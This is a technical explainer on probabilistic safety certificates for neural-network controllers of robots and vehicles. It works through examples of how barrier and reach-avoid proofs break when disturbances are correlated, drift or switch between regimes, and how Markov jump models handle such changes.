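# Safety guarantees for neural controllers when disturbances drift or switch between regimes

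## What does a probabilistic safety certificate assume about disturbances?

A neural controller is a neural network that turns the state of a machine, such as the position and speed of a drone, into a command for its motors or steering. Engineers mostly train these networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour over many trials, but a high reward does not prove that the machine will rarely crash. A probabilistic safety certificate is meant to provide that proof. It consists of a function that assigns a number to every state and a few inequalities that those numbers must satisfy. Verifying the inequalities proves that the machine stays out of its unsafe states with at least a stated probability.

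A probabilistic safety certificate treats disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise, loose ground and other drivers as random. Its proof needs a probability distribution for them, called the disturbance law. The usual certificates assume that one law holds throughout operation. Weather, terrain and traffic change the law, sometimes within minutes, so it matters exactly where the proof uses it.

Control theorists have long used Lyapunov functions to prove, without simulation, that a system settles down, and barrier functions to prove that a system without randomness stays safe. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, trace the random case back to barrier functions built on Ville's inequality, which limits how likely a nonnegative quantity is to reach a high level if it never rises on average. By 2018 researchers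 were training neural networks as Lyapunov functions for systems without randomness, and neural certificates for random systems followed in the early 2020s. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained a network as the certificate for two small control tasks. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) surveyed such work in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*.

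### The closed loop

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the state moves by the rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

Here x(t) is the state, π is the neural network, π(x(t)) is its command and w(t) is the disturbance. The function f describes the physics, which most of this work takes as known. The disturbances w(0), w(1), … are independent draws from one probability law μ. This is also called the nominal law, because the engineer assumed it when computing the certificate. The name distinguishes μ from the real law when the two differ.

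Cao and colleagues define the probability measure on whole disturbance sequences as the infinite product of the one-step law μ with itself. "Safe with probability 0.99" therefore means only that at least 99 in 100 runs would be safe if the disturbance at every step were drawn independently from μ.

The safety probability over a horizon T is the probability that the states x(0), …, x(T) all avoid the unsafe set when the system starts from the worst permitted state. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a target set before entering an unsafe one, such as the probability that a drone reaches its delivery point without hitting anything.

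In principle, one can compute the probability of success by working backwards from the final step. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) starts from this recursion. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x with k steps left. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it is the expected value of V_{k−1} at the next state, with the disturbance drawn from the same distribution μ at every step. But the state space is continuous, and dividing it into a grid requires too much computation in high dimensions. A certificate instead gives a bound on the probability, which is easier to prove than the exact value.

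### The bound b + cT

The simplest kind, a barrier certificate, is a function B with four properties:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≤ b for every initial state x.
3. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
4. E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x, where w has law μ.

The fourth, the expected-decrease condition, limits how much the certificate may rise on average in one step. The largest expected rise the proof permits is the allowance c, so the condition's name fits strictly only when c = 0. Together, these conditions imply that the probability of failure within T steps is at most b + cT. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, applied them to neural models of a closed loop, with noise they describe as stationary and Gaussian.

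To prove this, suppose the system starts in a permitted state, and freeze it at the first unsafe state it enters, if any. Let Z(t) be the value of B at the frozen system's state at time t.

1. At the start Z(0) ≤ b, by the second property. The law μ plays no part.
2. Suppose the system is still safe at step t. Whatever has happened so far, the next disturbance has law μ (first use of μ: the past does not alter the law of w(t)). The expected value of Z(t+1) is therefore the very expectation in the fourth property, and that is at most Z(t) + c (second use: the engineer checked the inequality under μ and no other law). If the system has already failed, Z does not move.
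3. Over T steps the expected value of Z rises by at most cT, so E[Z(T)] ≤ b + cT (third use: one allowance covers all T steps because one law does).
4. If the system has failed by step T, then Z(T) ≥ 1, by the third property. A nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least 1 with probability at most m, which is Markov's inequality. So the probability of failure is at most b + cT. Here μ plays no part again.

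The second step works for any disturbances, provided that at each time t the law of w(t), given the past, satisfies the fourth property with the same c. Independent draws from one law are the most convenient way to ensure this, but they aren't required. Methods for laws known only to lie in a set rely on this weaker condition.

A simple example shows how μ enters the bound. Let x be a vehicle's offset in metres from the centre of its lane, with the vehicle unsafe once it is a metre off. A rule that halves the offset at each step replaces the network, so the next offset is x/2 + w, where w is a gust with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Take B(x) = x². Its expected next value is x²/4 + 0.0001, which never exceeds x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. If the vehicle starts within 10 centimetres of the centre, b = 0.01. Over 500 steps the failure probability is at most 0.01 + 500 ×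 0.0001 = 0.06. This bound is extremely cautious for bell-shaped gusts, but it holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance, because the calculation used nothing else about w.

The bound also grows with each step. In the toy case it reaches 1 at step 9,900 and no longer guarantees anything. If c = 0, the bound doesn't grow, and Ville's inequality gives a failure probability of at most b for all time. Such a guarantee is often impossible. Cao and colleagues point out that a system with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set almost surely leaves that set eventually, so no certificate can show a positive chance of staying inside forever.

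*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) attributes some of the conservatism of existing finite-horizon methods to requiring one function to satisfy the same conditions at every step. It uses a certificate that varies with time instead. Mazouz and colleagues do the same for reach-avoid problems, replacing the uniform constant c with a separate slack term for each step. Their time-varying certificate does not protect against changes in the noise distribution, because their model still assumes that the noise is drawn independently from one distribution.

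### Certificates for reaching a target

A barrier certificate cannot show that the drone ever arrives. For that the field uses a reach-avoid supermartingale, a supermartingale being a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. In the version of Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, it is a continuous, nonnegative function V that meets three conditions for a desired success probability ρ:

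1. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) for every unsafe state x.
3. For some fixed ε > 0, E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1−ρ).

For ρ = 0.99, V must start at 1 or below and would have to reach 100 before the system could be unsafe. Because V falls on average at every step, the probability of this is at most 0.01 by Ville's inequality. This safety bound would hold even with ε = 0, but the strict decrease is needed to show that the system reaches the target. A nonnegative quantity cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, so with probability 1 the system either reaches the target or reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1−ρ). The second outcome has probability at most 1−ρ.

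This certificate has no horizon T, so the disturbances must follow μ until the system reaches the target. For a closely related certificate, Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach the target is at most V(x(0))/ε.

### Training and checking

For a neural controller, V is learned rather than written by hand. In the learner-verifier method that Chatterjee and colleagues survey, a learner trains V as a second neural network and may adjust π along with it. Its loss has a term for each condition: it penalises initial states where V exceeds 1, unsafe states where V is below 1/(1−ρ), and other states where the average of V over N sampled next states does not fall far enough. A further term keeps the networks from becoming too steep. A verifier then tries to prove the conditions for all states. If it finds counterexamples, the learner trains on them and the two steps repeat.

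A low training loss does not by itself prove that a learned certificate is valid. Sampling the disturbance w gives only statistical bounds on the expectation, and a finite set of training states leaves other states unchecked. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also warns that a learned certificate may violate the expected-decrease condition somewhere while looking sound on the training data.

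The verifier deals with the gaps between states by covering the state space with small boxes. For each box it pushes the ranges of the coordinates through the network layer by layer (interval bound propagation), which yields guaranteed lower and upper bounds on V over the whole box. That settles the first two conditions. For the third, in the version of Badings and colleagues, it looks at the centre x̃ of the box and demands a margin:

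E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK.

V_LB(x̃) is the lower bound on V over the box, and τ is the size of the box. K is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the next value of V can change as the state moves away from the centre. If the inequality holds at the centre, the expected decrease holds at every point of the box.

There remains the expectation over w, for which a neural network offers no known formula. So the verifier cuts the space of disturbances into cells C as well, and uses

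E[V(next state)] ≤ Σ Pr(w ∈ C) · (largest V(next state) for w in C),

with interval bounds again supplying an upper limit for each largest value. Suppose there are three cells with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and V at the next state is at most 5, 2 and 5 on them. The expectation is then at most 0.25 + 1.8 + 0.25 = 2.3, and if the right-hand side of the test is 2.4, the box passes. The three probabilities are the only trace of μ in the whole check. Everything else in it concerns the networks and the physics.

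If a box fails, the verifier splits it into smaller ones, unless the failure disproves the certificate, in which case the verifier returns the box to the learner. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. High values of ρ make verification harder still, since V must rise from 1 on the initial states to 1/(1−ρ) on the unsafe states, which is a million for ρ = 0.999999. Badings and colleagues let the network represent the logarithm of V, which needs to rise only to about 13.8 for the same ρ. With this change and tighter Lipschitz bounds, they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

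To avoid using a separate verifier, the more recent *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval bounds into the loss, so that a loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate's conditions hold. The method assumes continuous time and Brownian noise whose strength may depend on the state but not on time. It handles systems of up to five dimensions. A sampling variant handles larger systems, up to at least ten dimensions, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only with high confidence and excludes a small set of states.

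Other methods avoid a neural certificate. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) makes B constant on each cell of a partition, which turns the expectation into a sum and the joint search for B and a controller into a linear program. Its μ is a Gaussian with a fixed covariance, which determines the probability of moving from one cell to another. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value function, the estimate of future reward that reinforcement learning already produces. It proves that under a suitable reward this function encodes a certificate, but only for properties that hold with probability 1. Its experiments cover finite grid worlds.

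### Three assumptions, not one

Papers in this field usually assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed, with distribution μ. These are three separate assumptions, and each can fail while the other two hold. The lane example can illustrate all three.

Disturbances are not independent over time if gusts persist. Suppose each gust is 1 centimetre to the left or right with equal probability, but has the same direction as the previous gust with probability 0.9. Taken alone, each w(t) still has the mean and variance that the certificate assumes. But after a gust to the right, the next gust has a mean of 0.8 centimetres to the right. At an offset of about half a centimetre to the right, the expected rise in B is then 0.000121, which exceeds the allowance of 0.0001. The second step of the proof fails even though the distribution of each disturbance is correct and constant,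 because that step needs the distribution conditional on the past.

Even if the disturbances are drawn independently from a constant distribution, the engineer may have the wrong distribution. If the standard deviation is always 1.5 centimetres, the allowance should have been 0.000225, and the bound for 500 steps is 0.1225 instead of 0.06. More measurements would reveal the error.

Recent work has made the most progress on removing the assumption that the disturbance law is known. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use a finite sample of disturbances instead. With confidence at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, a certificate that passes their test ensures safety over a finite horizon with probability at least 1−ε. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic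 Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, extend this to unlimited time. Both papers still assume that the sample and all future disturbances are independent draws from the same law. They therefore rely more heavily on the law not changing, because it must also have stayed the same since the data were collected.

The infinite-time method first computes a robust invariant set, a region of safe states that no disturbance in a given bounded set can push the system out of. This part doesn't depend on probabilities, so it still holds if the disturbance distribution changes, as long as the disturbances stay within the same bounded set. The method uses the sample only to certify that the system reaches the region safely.

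The third way to fail is for the disturbance distribution to change over time. Suppose the gusts are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. No amount of morning data will reveal the afternoon's distribution. Pooling the whole day's data does not help much either, because the pooled standard deviation is about 2.2 centimetres, which is too high for the morning and too low for the afternoon.

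### Drift and regime switching

A disturbance is nonstationary if its law changes over time. Instead of a single law μ, it has a sequence of laws μ(0), μ(1), μ(2), …, where μ(t) is the law of w(t). The law can drift or switch between regimes.

Under drift, the disturbance distribution changes only slightly from one step to the next, but the changes add up. For example, wind strengthens over an afternoon, rain softens the soil under a field robot so that its wheels slip a little more each hour, and the gaps between cars shrink as rush hour approaches.

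Under regime switching, the system jumps between a finite number of operating conditions, called regimes or modes, each with its own disturbance distribution. For example, a squall line can turn calm air into a storm within a minute or two, and a delivery robot can roll from dry asphalt onto ice. Free-flowing traffic can also become stop-and-go, where the car in front brakes far more often and far harder.

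Whether a change in the disturbance counts as a drift or a jump depends partly on how often the controller acts. Fog that lifts over ten minutes is a slow drift for a controller that acts 50 times a second, because the change is spread over 30,000 steps. It is a jump for a controller that plans a new route every 15 minutes, because the fog can lift completely between two plans.

A change in the surroundings does not always make the disturbance nonstationary. If the robot's position is part of its state and the function f contains an accurate map of the ice, then f accounts for the change in grip, w can keep the same distribution, and the certificate covers the ice. If the ice is missing from the map, its effect becomes part of w, whose distribution can then change as the robot moves, and the certificate may no longer hold. A Markov jump system includes regime changes in the model in a similar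 way, by adding the current regime to the state and specifying the probabilities of switching.

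## How does a certificate computed for one regime fail when conditions switch?

When calm air turns into a storm, the certificate function B keeps the same value at every state, but its expected next value changes because the storm's disturbance distribution replaces the calm one. The expected-decrease condition may then hold only with a larger allowance than the one the engineer verified.

Suppose that B starts at b = 0.02 or below and that a mission lasts T = 100 steps. In calm air B rises by at most 0.0005 per step on average, and in a storm by at most 0.01. The proof of the bound b + cT only adds up expected rises, so each step can contribute the allowance of its own regime:

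| Weather during the mission | Calculation | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calm throughout | 0.02 + 100 × 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| 80 calm steps, 20 storm steps | 0.02 + 80 × 0.0005 + 20 × 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Storm throughout | 0.02 + 100 × 0.01 | 1.02 (no guarantee) |

Each storm step adds 0.0095 to the calm figure, regardless of when it occurs. An engineer who verified only the calm regime would report 0.07 in all three cases. To report 0.26, the engineer must also compute the storm allowance and know that the storm lasts at most 20 steps.

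Some papers explicitly assume steady conditions. *Meta-Learning Augmented MPC for Disturbance-Aware Motion Planning and Control of Quadrotors* (2024) derives an error bound by assuming that the wind hardly changes, on the grounds that it stays roughly constant while the algorithm runs. This assumption is reasonable for a short flight in settled weather, but not for a flight that meets a squall line.

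### A lost proof is not proof of danger

A bound above 1 gives no information about the failure probability, which may still be tiny. The lane vehicle from the previous section, which halves its offset at each step and has B(x) = x², shows how wide the range of possible probabilities is. Its allowance is the variance of the gusts, so the figures above correspond to gusts with a standard deviation of 2.2 centimetres in calm air and 10 centimetres in a storm.

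If the storm gusts follow a bell curve, the probability that the vehicle gets a metre off centre within 100 stormy steps is below one in a trillion. Suppose instead that the air is still except for occasional gusts, which occur with probability 0.01 per step and throw the vehicle a metre to one side. A vehicle that starts at the centre then fails within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Because the variance is 0.01 in both storms, the certificate gives the same useless bound for each.

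With the calm allowance, the condition in a storm is x²/4 + 0.01 ≤ x² + 0.0005, which fails only within about 11 centimetres of the centre, where the vehicle is furthest from danger. Beyond that distance, the steering reduces the offset by more than the gusts add.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* reports a similar harmless violation in an experiment. The researchers took a small simulated system with a valid certificate and, from step 100 of 400, added a random disturbance between 0 and 0.45 to the equation for one state variable. A solver then found a state at which the expected-decrease condition failed. A monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of a million runs, but none of those runs left the safe set.

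The same researchers got a very different result with a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained neural network. They rotated its motion commands or pushed its hand with a constant force while it opened a drawer or moved a bowl or a bottle. Without an emergency stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. This shows how badly a neural controller can do when conditions change. It does not test a proved bound, because the arm's barrier was only learned from data.

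When a certificate fails after conditions switch, the controller may or may not still reach its goal. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its goal and at each step moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance left, which must fall by 0.005 per step on average. A hill between positions 7 and 3 makes slips more likely. On the gentlest hill tested, average progress at the steepest point falls by a quarter, to 0.00375 per step. Progress is below the required 0.005 all over the hill, but the robot still approaches its goal on average. With the requirement lowered to 0.00375, the same function would still prove that the robot arrives, in an expected time of at most 2,667 steps instead of 2,000. On the steepest hill the definition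 allows, the robot always slips back at the midpoint, so it never gets past it.

How much change a certificate can tolerate depends on its slack, the gap between the allowance and the actual expected rise. In a heated building that Giacobbe and colleagues simulated, the certificate had slack in normal operation, but when the heaters lost 8% of their effect, the condition failed at about a quarter of the steps in a typical run. For a point mass under a standard linear controller, they set the allowance equal to the expected change under nominal noise, which left no slack, and 5% more noise broke the condition at every step.

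The closest test on neural controllers comes from the same paper. Giacobbe and colleagues took 16 pairs of controller and certificate from Badings and colleagues, left the networks unchanged and altered the conditions. They added slippery patches to a collision-avoidance task, shifting sensor errors to linear systems, random torques to a pendulum and a constant actuator error to a fourth kind of system. Their most sensitive monitor raised an alarm in 43.1% of the disturbed runs when it checked only whether the certificate rose on average. But they had also slowed the dynamics to get longer runs, and they did not verify the certificates for the slowed systems, even without disturbances. The figure therefore does not measure the share of valid certificates that the disturbances broke.

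### Why pooling the data does not help

If regimes persist, verifying a controller against a single average disturbance distribution can go badly wrong. Engineers might do this to avoid modeling regimes separately, fitting the distribution to data collected in all weather conditions.

Take a vehicle that can absorb one or two gusty steps but fails after three in a row. Gusts occur in 10% of steps and the mission lasts 100 steps. The only state that matters is the number of consecutive gusts so far, which is 0, 1, 2 or, after the third, failure. Let p be the probability of a gust after a calm step and q the probability of a gust after a gusty one:

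- From 0, the count moves to 1 with probability p and otherwise stays at 0.
- From 1, it moves to 2 with probability q and otherwise returns to 0.
- From 2, the vehicle fails with probability q and otherwise returns to 0.

Here p is the probability that a gust follows a calm step, q is the probability that a gust follows another gust, and gusts occur in 10% of steps. If gusts are independent, p = q = 0.1. If a gust persists with probability 0.9, then q = 0.9. Gusty spells must begin as often as they end in the long run, and 90% of steps are calm, so 0.9 × p = 0.1 × 0.1 and p = 1/90.

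In both cases the first step is gusty with probability 0.1. The vehicle fails at step 3 with probability 0.1 × q², which is 0.001 for independent gusts and 0.081 for persistent ones. It fails at step 4 if a calm first step is followed by three gusts, which has probability 0.9 × p × q², or 0.0009 for independent gusts and 0.0081 for persistent ones. The probability of failing at a later step n is a × p × q², where a is the probability that the vehicle is still running at step n − 3 and that this step is calm. The value of a starts at 0.9 and shrinks as the probability of earlier failure grows. Summing the failure probabilities through step 100 gives about 0.085 for independent gusts and about 0.62 for persistent ones.

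The failure probability also depends on the starting regime. With persistent gusts, it is about 0.58 after a calm first step and about 0.92 after a gusty one. The figure of 0.62 is the average of the two, weighted nine to one toward the calm start.

Checking a certificate against the pooled law would not reveal this. Let B be 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for counts of 0, 1 and 2, and 1 after failure, with c = 0.001. If every step independently has a 10% chance of a gust, the expected next values from the three counts are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. All three pass, and the bound on the failure probability over 100 steps is 0.1. With persistent gusts, the true failure probability is six times that bound, and the expected next value of B from a count of 2 is 0.9 instead of 0.1.

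The pooled test fails because it mixes calm and gusts in the ratio nine to one at every state. A vehicle with a count of 2 is in the middle of a gusty spell, so the ratio for its next step is one to nine. Because regimes persist, the vehicle is in the worse regime when it is most vulnerable, but the pooled test still offsets the rise of B in a gust with its fall in calm air.

Averaging the allowances, by contrast, is valid if each one holds at every state in its own regime. If storms make up a fifth of all steps, the average allowance in the calm/storm example is 0.0024 and the bound is 0.26, even if the storms persist. But this bound holds only on average over missions, so it doesn't apply to a mission known to start in a storm. If the weather never changes during a mission, the four in five missions that are calm have a bound of 0.07, and the stormy ones have no guarantee.

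The pooled law also doesn't show how persistent the gusts are. In *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), the simulated gust at each step is a fixed fraction of the last gust plus fresh noise, scaled to keep the variance the same. A histogram of single gusts looks the same whatever that fraction is. If gusts have a correlation time of one second and the controller acts 50 times a second, successive gusts have a correlation of 0.98. Researchers have studied control under correlated noise since the 1960s, as *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (2026) recounts, but a common approach still treats noise as an unmodelled disturbance with no structure in time.

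Pooling also hides drift. The simulations in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) push a vehicle in random directions. The distribution of push distances drifts slowly back and forth between small and large, and the controller has no information about this drift. Pooled over a full cycle, the distances are spread evenly between zero and the maximum. When the pushes are largest, every push is in the upper half of that range, and the average push is one and a half times the pooled average.

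### What a larger allowance cannot repair

In the example so far, the storm has only made B rise faster, at a rate the engineer could compute. A switch can also take the system into conditions the verifier did not check.

A certificate can fail, first, because the new regime produces disturbances outside the range that the nominal law permits. A gust above that range belongs to none of the verifier's disturbance cells, so the verifier gives no bound on the next value of B. Methods that learn from samples have the same problem. The robust barrier certificate of Wu and colleagues must satisfy its constraints for every disturbance in the sample, but a sample from calm days contains no storm gusts.

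Guarantees against the worst case depend even more directly on the assumed range. *SANDO* (2026), a method for planning a robot's path among moving obstacles, surrounds each obstacle with the region it could reach at an assumed top speed and plans a corridor that avoids these regions. An obstacle that moves faster can leave its region and enter the corridor. Assuming a much higher top speed enlarges the regions and leaves less room for the corridor. Lavaei (2025) warns in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* that assumed bounds may be violated in practice and that worst-case analysis tends to be too cautious. In one of the paper's case studies, no controller was safe against every disturbance within the bounds, but a probabilistic analysis did yield a controller.

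Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, tested what happens when disturbances exceed the range used in training. They trained a network to estimate the reach-avoid probability of a simulated one-legged hopping robot while random kicks changed its velocity by at most 0.15 metres per second. They then used the network as a shield. Whenever the estimated chance of success at the next state fell below 0.99, a cautious backup controller took over from a faster one. The task was to hop 6 metres without falling. The table gives the average number of successes in 100 attempts, over 11 repetitions.

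| Largest kick (m/s) | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.20 | 83.1 | 91.0 |

The shield helped at every noise level, and most where the noise exceeded the training range. But even with the shield, the failure rate rose from about 3% to 9% when the kicks grew by a third. The safety estimate is learned and unproven, so these results are not evidence about how a certificate would perform.

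Even at the training noise, the shielded robot fell short of 99 successes. Fontanari and colleagues think this happened because the faster controller led the robot into states unlike those in the training data. Certificates have a similar weakness, because the verifier usually checks them only inside a bounded region. If a storm carries the system out of that region, the network that represents B still outputs a value, but the proof doesn't cover it.

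A storm can also leave the system inside the region but in a state where B exceeds b, because the condition B(x) ≤ b covers only the permitted initial states. Suppose calm returns with 50 steps left and B at 0.3. The bound for the rest of the mission is then 0.3 + 50 × 0.0005 = 0.325, however small b was at launch.

Finally, a switch can change the neural network's input. The certificates in the previous section assume that the controller knows the state exactly, but many controllers rely on a camera or a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Rain or a shiny wall can produce readings unlike any in the training data, and the network may then steer badly even though the vehicle moves exactly as the model predicts.

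### An early bound on the change in risk

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, tried to bound the added risk from such changes without verifying the new system from scratch. They scored each run by how far it stayed from violating its safety requirement, and defined risk using the negative of that score. One of their risk measures is essentially the average of this negated score over the worst 10% of runs. If it is negative, even those runs stayed clear of a violation on average.

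Their main theorem compares a nominal and a perturbed system that use the same controller. Imagine running both with the same random draws, and suppose that their states are never more than Δ apart. Then no run can lose more than Δ of its margin, so

risk of the perturbed system ≤ risk of the nominal system + Δ.

The difficulty is to find Δ. The paper offers three ways:

- Lipschitz constants limit how fast the two runs can separate. The result can grow explosively. If the gap grows by 10% per step and new noise adds up to 1 millimetre each time, Δ reaches about 138 metres after 100 steps. The noise term also depends only on the largest possible noise, so Δ does not shrink when the two disturbance laws are nearly the same.
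- In some systems the controller keeps pulling nearby runs together, a property called incremental input-to-state stability. Δ then stays bounded over time, but one must first prove that the system has this property.
- If neither is available, one can simulate pairs of runs and replace Δ by the risk of the measured gap. This needs runs of the perturbed system, and the paper concedes that one could use those to estimate its risk directly.

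In the first case study, a one-tenth-scale model racing car had to take a right-hand turn in a hallway, guided by 21 lidar beams. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural controllers with idealised lidar and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three lidar models: the idealised one, one that lost five random beams for the whole run, and one that a generative network had learned from real lidar data. With idealised lidar, all six controllers had negative risk, between −0.080 and −0.030. The risk rose to between 0.078 and 0.201 with lost beams, and to between 0.103 and 0.184 with the learned model.

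The best controller in the nominal model ranked second to last with the learned lidar, while one of the weakest ranked first. The bounds, which add the measured gap to the risk with lost beams, were valid but 11 to 21 times the risk in simulations with the learned lidar.

In the second study, an underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline at a suitable distance for its sonar. The team trained four controllers on a simplified, partly linear model, rewarding each for keeping within a different distance range. They simulated 5,000 three-minute runs of each controller on that model, then 300 runs of each in a detailed physics simulator that stood in for the real world.

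| Controller | Risk, simplified model | Risk, physics simulator | Bound from the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 10 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| Range 15 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| Range 30 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Range 50 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

Here the order of the controllers was the same in both models, so the simplified model was useful for choosing among them. But it did not reliably show whether the chosen controller was safe, because the range-30 controller's risk went from negative to positive. The bound did not settle whether a controller was safe either, because it was positive for all four, including the two whose risk remained negative.

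## How are changing regimes modelled?

To prove anything about a drone that may meet a storm, an engineer first has to specify how storms begin and end. A common choice is a Markov jump system. It has a finite number of regimes, and the regime r(t) switches at random with probabilities that depend only on the present regime:

p_ij = Pr(r(t+1) = j | r(t) = i).

These numbers form the transition matrix P, whose rows each sum to 1. In general the regime can alter both the physics and the disturbance law:

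x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t), r(t)), where w(t) has law μ_{r(t)}.

*Multiplicative Barrier Certificates for Probabilistic Safety of Markov Jump Systems* (Samari, Della Rossa and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition that leaves out w, so the switching is the only source of randomness.

### How long regimes last

A stay in regime i lasts at least k steps if the chain remains there k − 1 times in a row, which has probability p_ii^(k−1). Summing these probabilities over k gives the mean:

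mean stay = 1 + p_ii + p_ii² + … = 1/(1 − p_ii).

Suppose calm turns to storm with probability 0.01 per step, and storm turns to calm with probability 0.04. Calm spells then last 100 steps on average, and storms last 25.

In the long run, storms begin as often as they end. If s is the share of time spent in storms, then (1 − s) × 0.01 = s × 0.04, so s = 0.2. For any two-regime chain that switches both ways, the long-run share of time in regime 2 is p_12/(p_12 + p_21).

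The shares of time spent in each regime do not determine P. If both switching probabilities were ten times smaller, storms would still fill a fifth of the time, but they would last 250 steps on average. The starting regime also affects the probability of a storm for a while. After a calm start, the probability of a storm at step t is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^t), where 0.95 is 1 − 0.01 − 0.04. A 100-step mission therefore has about 16 storm steps on average if it starts in calm air and about 36 if it starts in a storm.

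When regimes change the physics, studying each one separately can be misleading. Becker and Hermanns (2026), in *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic*, point out that a system can be unstable when it switches between regimes that are each stable, and stable when it switches between regimes that are each unstable. Samari and colleagues give an example of the second case. One regime more than doubles the first of two coordinates and sets the second to zero, while the other sets the first to zero and more than doubles the second. Under either regime alone, a coordinate can grow without limit, but the first switch between them sets both to zero.

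### Adding the regime to the state

When regimes persist, the state x(t) alone is usually not a Markov process, because past gusts carry information about the next one. The pair (x, r) removes this dependence on the past. From state x in regime i, the probability that the next state lies in a set A and the next regime is j equals

p_ij × μ_i(all w for which f(x, π(x), w, i) lies in A),

provided that the gust and the next switch are independent given the present regime. Time does not appear in this formula, so the pair follows one fixed transition law. Becker and Hermanns write the same formula for linear systems without noise.

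One can also restore the independent, identically distributed draws assumed in the proof of the bound b + cT. For the lane vehicle, let u(t) be uniform between 0 and 1 and v(t) follow a fixed distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with all draws independent.

1. In calm air the gust is 2.2 × v(t) centimetres, and a storm follows if u(t) < 0.01.
2. In a storm the gust is 10 × v(t) centimetres, and the storm continues if u(t) < 0.96.

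The regime r is part of the state, along with x, and the random inputs (u, v) have a fixed distribution. The proof for an unchanging disturbance distribution can therefore be applied to a certificate that depends on both x and r.

This works only if P is fixed and known. If P changes in an unmodelled way, the transition law of the pair changes too. If P is fixed but unknown, the pair still has a fixed law, but the engineer cannot compute the expectation in the expected-decrease condition. Even with a fixed transition law, the probability of a storm can vary from step to step, for example after a calm start.

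All of this holds even if the controller doesn't know the regime, provided it uses only x. A controller that adapts to the regime must know the current one, and Terra (2026) notes in *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations* that much of the theory assumes the controller can observe the true mode.

### More realistic switching

The switching probabilities P may vary with time, because storms are more likely at some hours and in some seasons. If the pattern repeats every day, adding the time of day to the state gives a fixed transition law again. With 20-minute steps, a day has 72 steps, so two regimes become 144 combinations of regime and time. The time of day advances predictably, so it adds no randomness, but the engineer needs switching probabilities for each of the 72 steps and has far less data for each.

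**Semi-Markov models.** If the probability p_ii of staying in regime i is the same at every step, the lengths of stays follow a geometric distribution. The most likely length is one step, and a storm that has lasted for hours is no more likely to end at the next step than one that has just begun. *Stability Optimization of Positive Semi-Markov Jump Linear Systems via Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the continuous-time equivalent, exponentially distributed stays, as a limitation of Markov jump models. Semi-Markov models allow any distribution of stay lengths. *Stabilization of continuous-time Markov/semi-Markov jump linear systems via finite data-rate feedback* (2021) also lets the distribution depend on which regime comes next.

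*Analysis of sojourn time distributions for semi-Markov models* (Francis-Staite and White, 2022) describes a stay in a regime by ρ(k), the probability that the stay continues once it has lasted k steps. If ρ is constant, the length of the stay has a geometric distribution. If ρ(1) = 0.9, ρ(2) = 0.5 and ρ(3) = 0, the stay lasts one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. When ρ varies like this, the regime forms a Markov chain only together with the time since the last switch. A model of a storm that can last up to 50 steps therefore needs 50 copies of the storm regime, one for each step.

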